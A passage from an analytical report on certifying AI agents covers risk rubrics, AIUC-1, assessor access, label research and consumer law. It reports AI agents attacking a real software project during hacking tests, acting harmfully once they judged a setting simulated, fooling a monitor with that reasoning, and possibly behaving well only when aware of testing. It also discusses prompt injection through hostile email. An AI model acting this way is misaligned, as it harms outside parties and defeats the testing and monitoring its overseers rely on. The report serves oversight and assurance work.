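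AIUC recommends the opposite approach, in which the agent can use only approved tools, within set limits, and has only the access its task requires. The property firm's agent, for example, might be allowed to read only one tenant's record at a time and write only to the address on file.

The logs should record what the agent did. AIUC advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not match how it reached a decision. It prefers a record of the inputs, the tools the agent used and their settings, who approved the action, and what happened next. A later test by Anthropic supports this advice. Anthropic ran a new monitor on the worst of the incidents it disclosed in July, and the monitor missed it after reading the model's reasoning and concluding that the target was only a simulation.

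A stop button also needs testing. The vendor should be able to say when someone last used it, how long the agent took to stop, and what happened to messages already on their way out.

All this evidence goes out of date when the agent changes. AIUC's triggers for a new assessment include a different model or model version, new instructions, tools or data sources, wider permissions, longer memory, and a serious incident. AIUC recommends retesting only what the change affects, which is sensible if the vendor can show that the rest is unaffected.

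### The same model drafting and then sending email

Brinsa points out that the same model can run both an assistant that drafts an email for review and an agent that is allowed to send it and open attachments, and that a single approval for both would hide the decision that created the exposure. A scoring rubric makes the difference between the assistant and the agent easier to see.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The highest score sets the agent's overall risk as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), so a single 3 makes it high risk whatever its average.

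The scores below are one reading of the rubric for the property firm. In both versions, the agent reads the mailbox and the tenant database. In the first, an employee checks each draft and sends it herself. In the second, the agent opens attachments and sends its own replies, though staff can watch it and step in.

| Dimension | Drafts email | Sends email and opens attachments | Reason for any change |
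|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | Staff can intervene but don't approve each message |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 2 | One reply can set off the next |
| Action authority | 1 | 2 | A draft is advice; a sent message isn't |
| System reach | 2 | 2 | |
| Blast radius | 1 | 3 | Mistakes reach the public |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | |
| Reversibility | 1 | 3 | Nobody can recall a sent email |
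| Control authority | 1 | 1 | |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | |
| Aggregation risk | 2 | 2 | |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 3 | Data can leave the firm |
| Total | 16 | 25 | |
| Average | 1.33 | 2.08 | |
| Risk tier | Medium | High | |

Six of the twelve scores rise, even though the model and any certificate the vendor holds stay the same. For a high-risk agent, the framework recommends controls such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring. For a medium-risk agent, it recommends limits on behaviour, a kill switch and better monitoring.

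The tier is less informative than the scores behind it. Someone who considers tenants' records "regulated" rather than "confidential" data would give data sensitivity a 3, and both versions would then be high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users will score differently. The tier can also hide improvements. If the firm limited the agent to addresses on file and held each message for ten minutes, egress and reversibility would each fall to 2. The total would drop to 23, but the agent would stay in the high tier because its mistakes could still reach the public. Liu and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that no number of low scores should offset a high one. The rule is good for deciding which agents to examine closely, but it won't help the office manager choose between two fixes.

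Opening attachments doesn't by itself raise any of the scores. The twelve dimensions cover what an agent can reach and how data can get out, but not who can give the agent instructions. The hostile email is dangerous because its sender can do so. The drafting version faces the same danger, with an employee as the last check.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, that covers this gap. It describes each risk by where it starts, how the failure happens and what harm follows. One kind of failure is "external manipulation", in which somebody tricks the agent. The office manager could write that a stranger might use an attachment to trick the agent (external manipulation) into misusing its ability to handle files, causing a data breach. The framework also lists "official communication"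 as a capability, meaning that an agent contacts outsiders on an organisation's behalf without human oversight. Only the sending version has this capability. Both teams abbreviate their framework to ARC, so a vendor that mentions an "ARC assessment" should specify which one it used.

Neither method measures how the agent behaves, so an agent that obeys one hostile message in ten gets the same scores as an agent that obeys one in ten thousand. The scores do show which tests are worth paying for.

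### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC, the startup behind the filing quoted above, runs AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents that it launched in 2025. In October 2026 it partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, which governs SOC 2 reports. Their joint certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

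The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Several directly address the office manager's worries. The vendor must limit the agent's access to data and block unauthorised use of tools. At least every three months, a third party must test whether the agent can be made to take unauthorised actions, open restricted information or exceed its role. Quarterly adversarial tests include prompt injection, the technique behind the hostile email. On her sheet, "hostile instructions" and "misuse of tools" would now be marked "tested".

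For weapons and cyberattacks, the standard requires the vendor to "implement or document guardrails", and the main evidence it lists is the model developer's own test results. A vendor could therefore meet both requirements by filing the developer's documents, without testing anything. This division of labour is reasonable, since a company that sells an email agent should not be running experiments on pathogens, but it means the certificate adds no new evidence about those dangers.

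Some requirements a buyer might take for granted are optional, including monitoring the agent across categories of risk, sending risky outputs to a person for review, and letting users pause or stop the agent. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control. The office manager should ask which of these the vendor selected.

Accredited auditors examine the vendor's controls once a year, while AIUC runs quarterly tests and issues the certificate. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should also ask for the latest quarterly results. Zeltser adds that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data, so a scope that says only "the agent" may not cover the product on offer.

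Zeltser's main concern is AIUC's commercial position. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Schellman, one of the auditors, AIUC's team also helps applicants fix gaps before it tests them. Schellman says it only assesses. The "third party" that tests an agent may therefore have advised the vendor on how to pass. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated.

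AIUC's founders reply that their insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. They have a point, since TRUSTe paid nothing when its members sent spam. But the incentive covers only losses that AIUC insures, so it is weak if a certified vendor never buys a policy, and it doesn't apply to harms that the policy excludes. AIUC's claims records could also help estimate the certificate's likelihood ratio, but only if it insures uncertified agents too, so that the two groups can be compared.

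Before the partnership with the AICPA, Zeltser objected that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's own authority. The AICPA's backing partly answers that objection. It doesn't by itself separate the company that advises from the company that tests, so buyers should still ask who did each job for the vendor.

AIUC is fairly open about all this. It disclosed its commercial interest to the regulators, and warned that this kind of assurance doesn't guarantee safety and that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create false confidence. The sales material is less careful. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* tells vendors that the certificate helps to show their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment", which an auditor can't know about a deployment it has never seen.

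Even so, an AIUC-1 certificate is much better evidence about the property firm's agent than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because somebody has attacked the agent and recorded what it did.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

The best independent evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the few organisations to which developers give inside access. How much these assessors can see and publish depends mostly on their agreements with the developers.

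METR got eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The two sides can extend that time, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much as METR thinks necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it.

OpenAI gave METR free access to its models for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. A report on either company should state whether the assessors could use the models, read the records and question the staff, and whether the company could cut or delay what the assessors published.

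Redactions can greatly limit what readers can check, even when the developer makes them in good faith. Suppose an assessor concludes that a model is safe to release, and the developer removes the most informative evidence from the published report because it would help competitors. Readers then have to take the assessor's word for the conclusion. When a report contains redactions, readers should look for the assessor's own view of how much the redactions matter.

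METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents because Anthropic agreed to it, and a developer can also decline. Brinsa cites a *Financial Times* report from September that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of a major release. Anthropic hasn't explained why, and Brinsa acknowledges that the decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's own. AISI had no power to require access. A regulator who relies on reports from outside evaluators should therefore check that one exists for the current model rather than the previous one.

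### Why Anthropic's tests gave no warning

Good safety evidence can also give false assurance, and Anthropic's is the best-documented case. The company tests its models at length before release and publishes the results. In September 2026, it admitted that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within the permitted targets. In the incidents, an outside partner's mistake created such conditions. Each run also involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which gives a model far more opportunity to go wrong than a short test does.

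Before July, Anthropic had published mild cases of recklessness and motivated reasoning in its models. Someone who had read those results would have known that both were possible, but would still have underestimated how far the models might go. The office manager made the same kind of mistake. In both cases the tests were real and the reports accurate, but the danger lay outside what anyone had tested.

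Anthropic has since added tests of this kind but expects that other gaps remain. It regards building tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use as an unsolved problem.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that testing before release is necessary but that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated approval. The office manager can do the same on a small scale by letting the agent send only routine replies for the first month and reading all of them.

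### The disagreement of October 23, 2026

In July 2026, a Claude Mythos 5 agent that UK AISI was testing acted against a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It later reviewed 122 of them, involving several models, and found that the great majority had gone as intended, with 19 exceptions across 10 runs.

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of this incident. Both had replayed the situation with newer Claude models. According to Brinsa, Anthropic found that these models began the attack in 0 to 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5.

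That looks like a large improvement. Anthropic thinks most of it is real and doubts that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) explains the difference. AISI considers it unclear whether the lower rate reflects better alignment or greater awareness. In AISI's own evaluations, the newer models talk about being tested far more often, and a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone.

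The replays alone can't settle this. Suppose a newer model recognises the test in 90% of replays and never attacks in those, but attacks in 83% of the rest, the same rate as Mythos 5. Testers would see an overall attack rate of 8.3%, almost the same as for a model that had truly improved and attacked 8% of the time whether or not it recognised the test. In a real situation of the same kind, the first model would attack about ten times as often as the second.

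A model's awareness that it is being tested could also make it look worse than it is. In September, Anthropic built its own simulation of the worst of its four incidents. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that believes nobody can get hurt might attack more freely than it would in reality.

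What a model writes about its situation is a poor guide to what drives its actions, so comparing replays in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't may not separate the two explanations. When Anthropic edited the record of Mythos 5's incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

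AISI has been working on ways to measure awareness directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. The researchers also tested how well the models could tell an evaluation from real use. They could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so even a government institute had less evidence for one developer than for another.

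For now, AISI's caution is the safer basis for a decision, because a buyer or regulator who wrongly assumes that the newer models are as safe as the replays suggest will discover the mistake through an incident. Anthropic may still be right, and it knows more about its models than anyone outside the company. The replays also concern a model in the middle of a hacking exercise, so neither 13% nor 83% is an estimate of how often an email agent will misbehave.

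The office manager can avoid part of the problem by relying on limits outside the model. If the mail server blocks tenants' files from going to any address that isn't on record, the block works whether or not the model treats the situation as a test, and the vendor can demonstrate this in an afternoon. The server won't stop the agent from writing something false to the right tenant, so she also needs tests of the agent's behaviour and someone to read what it sends.

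## Wording a certificate so that it does not overclaim

The office manager started looking for the missing evidence late because nothing on the "responsible AI" seal indicated that any was missing. The issuer could have told her in two or three sentences. Some research can help issuers with the wording, but most of it concerns cybersecurity labels for smart devices, such as speakers and televisions. Researchers usually measure whether people like a label, understand it or choose the product, not whether they end up with the right amount of confidence.

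### A pass mark or graded levels

A pass mark is easy to understand, but it treats a vendor that barely met the criteria like one that far exceeded them. Grades separate the two and give vendors a reason to improve.

Grades also make people more likely to choose a product. In a trial that the Australian government's behavioural economics team, BETA, began in July 2021, almost 6,000 people chose smart devices in an online shopping exercise. BETA's *Helping consumers buy better smart devices* (2025) reports that a shield with four possible grades made people 19 percentage points more likely to choose a device than if it had no label. Labels that gave the end date for guaranteed security updates increased the likelihood by 13 or 14 points. The trial did not measure what people thought the grade meant, and a more persuasive label does more harm if people misread it.

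People may not notice what a grade stands for. Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb (2025), in *IoT labels' impact on security and privacy concerns*, showed 179 Americans a fictional smart speaker and described a government labelling scheme. In the graded version, level 1 required only the manufacturer's own declaration, while level 2 required an outside audit. Participants' concern did not differ measurably between the two levels, and they found the level 2 label harder to understand. Only about 26 people saw each version, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Singapore's actual scheme would be just as easy to misread, because its top three levels all require the same 13 security provisions and differ in how thoroughly someone checks them.

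Manufacturers in voluntary schemes also tend not to display low grades. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. A manufacturer with a poor grade therefore has little reason to display it. Hiding the grade does the manufacturer little harm if people rate unlabelled products as average, as Pfeuffer found for AI.

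A pass mark is probably the safer choice for a voluntary AI ethics certificate, though the evidence is thin. *A Lemon by Any Other Label*, a survey of security labels, found too little research to say what makes a label effective, and recommended keeping labels simple. An issuer can still describe in words how thorough the check was, such as "tested by our staff" or "based on the vendor's documents". This matters because a weak check can let fake products through. Chiang and colleagues recall that in 2010 a US government watchdog obtained Energy Star certificates for fake products, including a gas-powered alarm clock.

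### One overall score or separate results

Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people about AI labels, most of whom worked with AI. The researchers showed them labels for two models that recognise images. Each label gave four measurements and a letter grade that combined them:

| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
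| Accuracy | 63% | 81% |
| Robustness to corrupted images | 59% | 68% |
| Energy per use | 0.6 watt-seconds | 1.6 watt-seconds |
| Running time per use | 1.3 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The model with the A gets 37% of images wrong, about twice as many as the model with the C. It got the better grade because it uses less energy and time. That is a reasonable way to grade models for some purposes, but a hospital that chose a model by its grade would get the worse one for reading scans. One interviewee asked how much each measurement counted toward the grade, which the label didn't show.

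An overall score for an ethics certificate would have the same problem, since excellent privacy could make up for poor security. It would also hide untested dangers if the issuer averaged only the results it had. Those dangers would not affect the score, which would look as complete as if they had been tested.

People can misread a certificate even when it reports each result separately. One of Fischer's interviewees thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely hallucinated, a problem these image models don't have. An issuer should therefore describe in ordinary words what it tested. For example, readers are less likely to overinterpret "gave the same answers when we changed applicants' names" than "fair".

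The interviewees liked the simple label but missed the detail, and some suggested a second page to explain the measurements. Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues had tried something similar for smart devices in *Ask the Experts* (2020), with a short first layer and a longer second one. All 15 consumers they interviewed understood the first layer. Some of the second was too technical for them, but they all wanted it anyway, partly so they could look up unfamiliar terms.

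Both studies are small, and neither tested whether people trusted a product too much. Fischer's volunteers included five former colleagues of the researchers, and the labels had nothing to do with ethics or safety. The studies support using a short summary that leads to further details, but an issuer still has to decide what goes in the summary. Chiang and colleagues cite research in which people were reluctant to scan codes for further details because scanning was inconvenient or they distrusted the codes. If an issuer puts the limits of its tests behind such a code, many buyers will probably never see them.

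### A list of what nobody tested

In Chiang's survey, a cybersecurity label reduced people's concern about privacy roughly as much as their concern about security. More than 75% of those who saw no label were at least somewhat concerned about each, compared with fewer than 45% of those who saw one. The researchers had introduced the scheme as a way to increase "security and privacy transparency", so participants had good reason to connect the two, even though the result looks like people trusting the label beyond what it covered.

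An issuer could try to limit such spread by listing what nobody tested. None of these label experiments included such a list, and the nearest evidence is mixed:

- FinBot's certificate came with a warning and didn't raise trust, but nobody saw the certificate without the warning.
- Lanero's 15-minute talk failed to correct what students believed about a food logo.
- In Chiang's survey, people who read that manufacturers vouched for their own products were about as reassured as those who read about independent audits. They may have passed over a plain sentence about how little the label involved, though the groups were small.
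- Fischer's interviewees hardly mentioned energy use until they saw it on a label, and then began weighing it against accuracy. A line about hostile email might similarly prompt a buyer to ask about it.

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* also reports that, judging by participants' comments, the labels did not create a false sense of security. Such comments are weak evidence, because people with a false sense of security don't know that they have one.

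The recommendation to print a list of untested dangers therefore rests on reasoning rather than on an experiment. A buyer can't take account of a gap she doesn't know about, and adding a sentence takes the issuer almost no effort. But no list can name every danger, and a reader may assume that someone tested whatever is missing from it. The issuer can reduce this risk by stating that it tested nothing beyond the named criteria, and then giving the untested dangers as examples.

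A vendor whose certificate lists untested dangers may look worse than a competitor whose certificate has no such list, so a scheme should require the list from everyone it certifies. The issuer's lawyers will want to keep adding exclusions to protect the issuer, which would make the list too long for anyone to read. Three or four dangers that matter for the product's intended use are enough.

### The version, tools and permissions

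The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) warns that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. It also points out that AI systems change gradually with each release, whereas certification may assume a fixed product.

Naming the version deals with part of this problem. Fischer's prototype labels listed the model's name, the hardware and software used in the test, the set of test images and the month of issue. An engineer could repeat the test from these details, but interviewees from other fields didn't always recognise the names. A certificate for an agent therefore needs a plain description of what the agent could do during the test as well. The office manager can't tell from "version 3.2" whether the results cover the way she plans to use the agent, but she can see that they don't if she reads that it "could draft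 email but not send it".

A version number on a certificate lets buyers tell when the certificate is out of date. Vendors may object that they release updates every few weeks, so the certificate would soon look out of date, but omitting the number would only hide that from buyers. A vendor that rents its model may not know the exact version, in which case the issuer should state that too. A management-system certificate has no version to name, so its issuer could add, "We did not test any product."

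### An expiry date

The issuer should put the date of the tests before the expiry date and make it at least as prominent. A certificate's expiry date only shows when the issuer's approval runs out, but "Valid until April 2029" could easily sound like a promise that the product will be safe until then. BETA's trial shows that people respond to dates on labels, but its dates marked the end of guaranteed security updates, which a manufacturer can promise in advance. Some of Fischer's interviewees also wanted labels to show more clearly how current the results were.

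How long a certificate should last is a matter of judgment. According to Chiang and colleagues, every two years Finland reviews devices that carry its cybersecurity label, and products that fail or skip the review lose the label. Germany can test a labelled product at any time. For an agent whose model may change several times a year, 12 months seems a sensible maximum age for test results. A shorter period would keep the evidence fresher but make certification harder for small vendors to afford.

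### Changes that trigger a new review

An expiry date is not enough, because a vendor can replace the model the day after the audit. AIUC's list of changes that call for a new assessment is a good starting point, but the issuer has to make someone responsible for acting on them. The issuer could require the vendor to report such a change before release, and could mark the affected results as out of date in a public register until someone repeats the tests.

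If every change to a system suspended its certificate, a vendor might delay an urgent security fix to stay certified. The issuer could let vendors deploy such fixes immediately and require a new test within, say, 30 days.

Triggers also miss changes that the vendor did not make. The Certification Working Group notes that an AI system can drift from its intended behaviour as its data and users change, or because of attacks. The vendor may then have nothing to report, so a certificate needs an expiry date as well as triggers.

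### "Certified responsible AI", rewritten

Suppose the property firm's vendor had a product certificate consisting of the words "certified responsible AI". If the auditors had examined only fairness and privacy, an honest version might look like this (all the names are invented):

> **Fairness and privacy tested, March 2026**
>
> TenantDesk 3.2, running on the model Example-4, met the 2025 Harbour Criteria for fairness and privacy when Harbour Assurance tested it in March 2026. During the tests, the agent could read email and tenants' records and draft replies, but could not send them. Harbour tested nothing else. For example, it did not test whether the agent follows hostile instructions in email, what the agent does when it can send messages itself, or whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. These results expire on March 31, 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or permissions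 change. The full report and current status are in Harbour's public register.

Each change is meant to prevent a particular misreading:

| Change | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| "Fairness and privacy" replaces "responsible" | Treating the seal as a verdict on the whole product |
| "Tested" replaces "certified" | Mistaking an audit of procedures for a test of the agent, or the reverse |
| The product and model have names | Applying the results to another product or a later model |
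| The criteria have a name and year | Having no way to find out what "met them" means |
| The agent's permissions appear in plain words | Letting the agent send email because a version that couldn't send any passed |
| "Nothing else" comes before the examples | Assuming that someone tested every danger missing from the list |
| The date of the tests is in the heading | Relying on old results because the certificate is still valid |
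| Changes can end the certificate early | Relying on it after the vendor replaces the model |

The heading is short enough to use as the seal, so people who never open the certificate would still see the most important limits. The issuer could check the wording by showing it to 20 buyers and asking them whether anyone had tested the agent with a hostile email. If several wrongly say yes, the wording needs more work.

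### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived consumers. TRUSTe had said on its website that it recertified companies holding its privacy seals every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also given its clients model wording that described it as a non-profit, and it didn't require them to update that wording after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

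TRUSTe paid $200,000 under a settlement with the FTC that prohibited it from misrepresenting how and when it certifies companies, and from giving other companies the means to do so, such as inaccurate model wording. The FTC approved the final order in March 2015, after a public comment period (FTC, 2015). The FTC explained that "seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers" (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

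The TRUSTe case gives issuers a good reason to promise only the reviews they will carry out. An AI certifier that prints "reviewed every year" and skips a year would repeat TRUSTe's mistake. The order binds only TRUSTe, but other certifiers should also be careful with the press releases and badges they draft for clients.

The FTC's case against TRUSTe is a poor precedent for the office manager, because the FTC did not accuse TRUSTe of awarding a seal that people thought covered more than it did. The charges also left out Edelman's finding that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than others. The office manager's certificate was accurate, and the vendor may have passed every review on time.

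### The EU's rule on claims about a whole product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) bans claims about an entire product when they are true of only one aspect of it, but the ban covers only environmental claims. Its example is a product described as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled. The ban took effect on September 27, 2026, according to Clancy's *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (2026).

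The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which gives its staff's preliminary views, says that such claims are on a list of practices prohibited in all circumstances, so authorities don't have to show that a claim affected what anyone bought. A separate ban covers vague claims such as "climate-friendly", but a seller can avoid it by stating clearly and prominently, in the same place, what the claim means. If there is no room for that, the seller should generally not make the claim.

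The directive's ban would be a good model for AI seals. Labeling a product "Responsible AI" when its auditors examined only privacy is much like labeling a product "recycled" when only its packaging is. The directive warns sellers against calling a product "responsible" on environmental grounds alone, because the word also implies social qualities. But the ban doesn't apply to claims about AI safety.

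Other EU consumer law might apply to a certificate that overclaims. The law that the directive amended covers all sectors and prohibits traders from misleading consumers about a product's risks or the results of tests on it. A presentation can be misleading even if every fact in it is correct, but authorities would have to show, case by case, that it was likely to change an average consumer's decision. This would be difficult for an AI seal, because researchers have barely measured how seals affect beliefs about particular dangers.

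The directive also bans voluntary "sustainability labels" that lack a proper certification scheme. These include labels that promote a product's social characteristics, such as equal treatment and ethical commitments. An AI fairness seal might qualify, though the directive's main examples are matters such as working conditions and animal welfare. If it did, its scheme would need public criteria, a way to withdraw the label, and a monitor legally separate from the scheme's owner. These requirements are sensible for AI seals whether or not the law applies.

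None of this would have protected the office manager directly, because EU consumer law covers sales to consumers and her firm is a business. Individual countries may extend the protection to businesses, but otherwise she would depend on her contract and other laws.

### Should every certificate cover dangerous capabilities?

Better wording can tell readers about a gap in testing, but it can't close the gap. Some people would prefer every AI certification scheme to test for dangerous capabilities. If buyers treat a seal as a quick sign that a product is safe, many will never read a list of exceptions, so the surest remedy is to test what they assume someone tested. Requiring these tests would also make vendors ask their model suppliers for evidence they might otherwise never request.

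Defenders of narrow certificates reply that an accurate fairness certificate is honest and useful. A tenant whom an AI system might reject has good reason to care about fairness, whatever information about pathogens the model can provide. Small vendors also can't do the extra tests, because they rent models that other companies built. The Certification Working Group lists ready-made models and systems assembled from opaque parts among the unsolved problems of certification. It adds that nobody has settled which company is responsible for which layer of such a system. Under the new requirement, a vendor would probably just file the model developer's documents, as AIUC-1 already allows.

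A broader certificate could increase false assurance even if it were better evidence. In an invented example, a buyer initially thinks there is a 60% chance that a product is safe from some danger. A narrow certificate with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 would justify raising this to 65%, but she raises it to 70%. A broader certificate, backed by the developer's documents, has a ratio of 1.5 and would justify 69%, but she raises her estimate to 85% because it is labelled as covering "safety". Her excess confidence is then 16 points instead of 5. A broad certificate backed by demanding tests could reduce the excess instead.

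A certificate's scope should depend on who can run each test. Any scheme that certifies agents as products should require tests with hostile email, while the model's developer should test whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The vendor's certificate should state where to find the developer's results for that exact model, but not add its own pass mark.

Every certificate could include the same short list of dangers and mark each one as tested, covered by a supplier's evidence, or not examined. The Certification Working Group argues that governments should set the objectives of AI certification, because standards bodies lack the legitimacy to do so and buyers can't compare certificates without common objectives. A government could also set the list and revise it every year as new dangers emerge, though the group doesn't propose such a list.

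The group expects the first widely used AI certificates to be incomplete but still thinks they can raise standards considerably. That is a good reason not to wait for a scheme that covers everything. With a common list, the office manager's certificate could have been just as incomplete, but it would have marked "hostile instructions in email" as "not examined" before she connected the mailbox.
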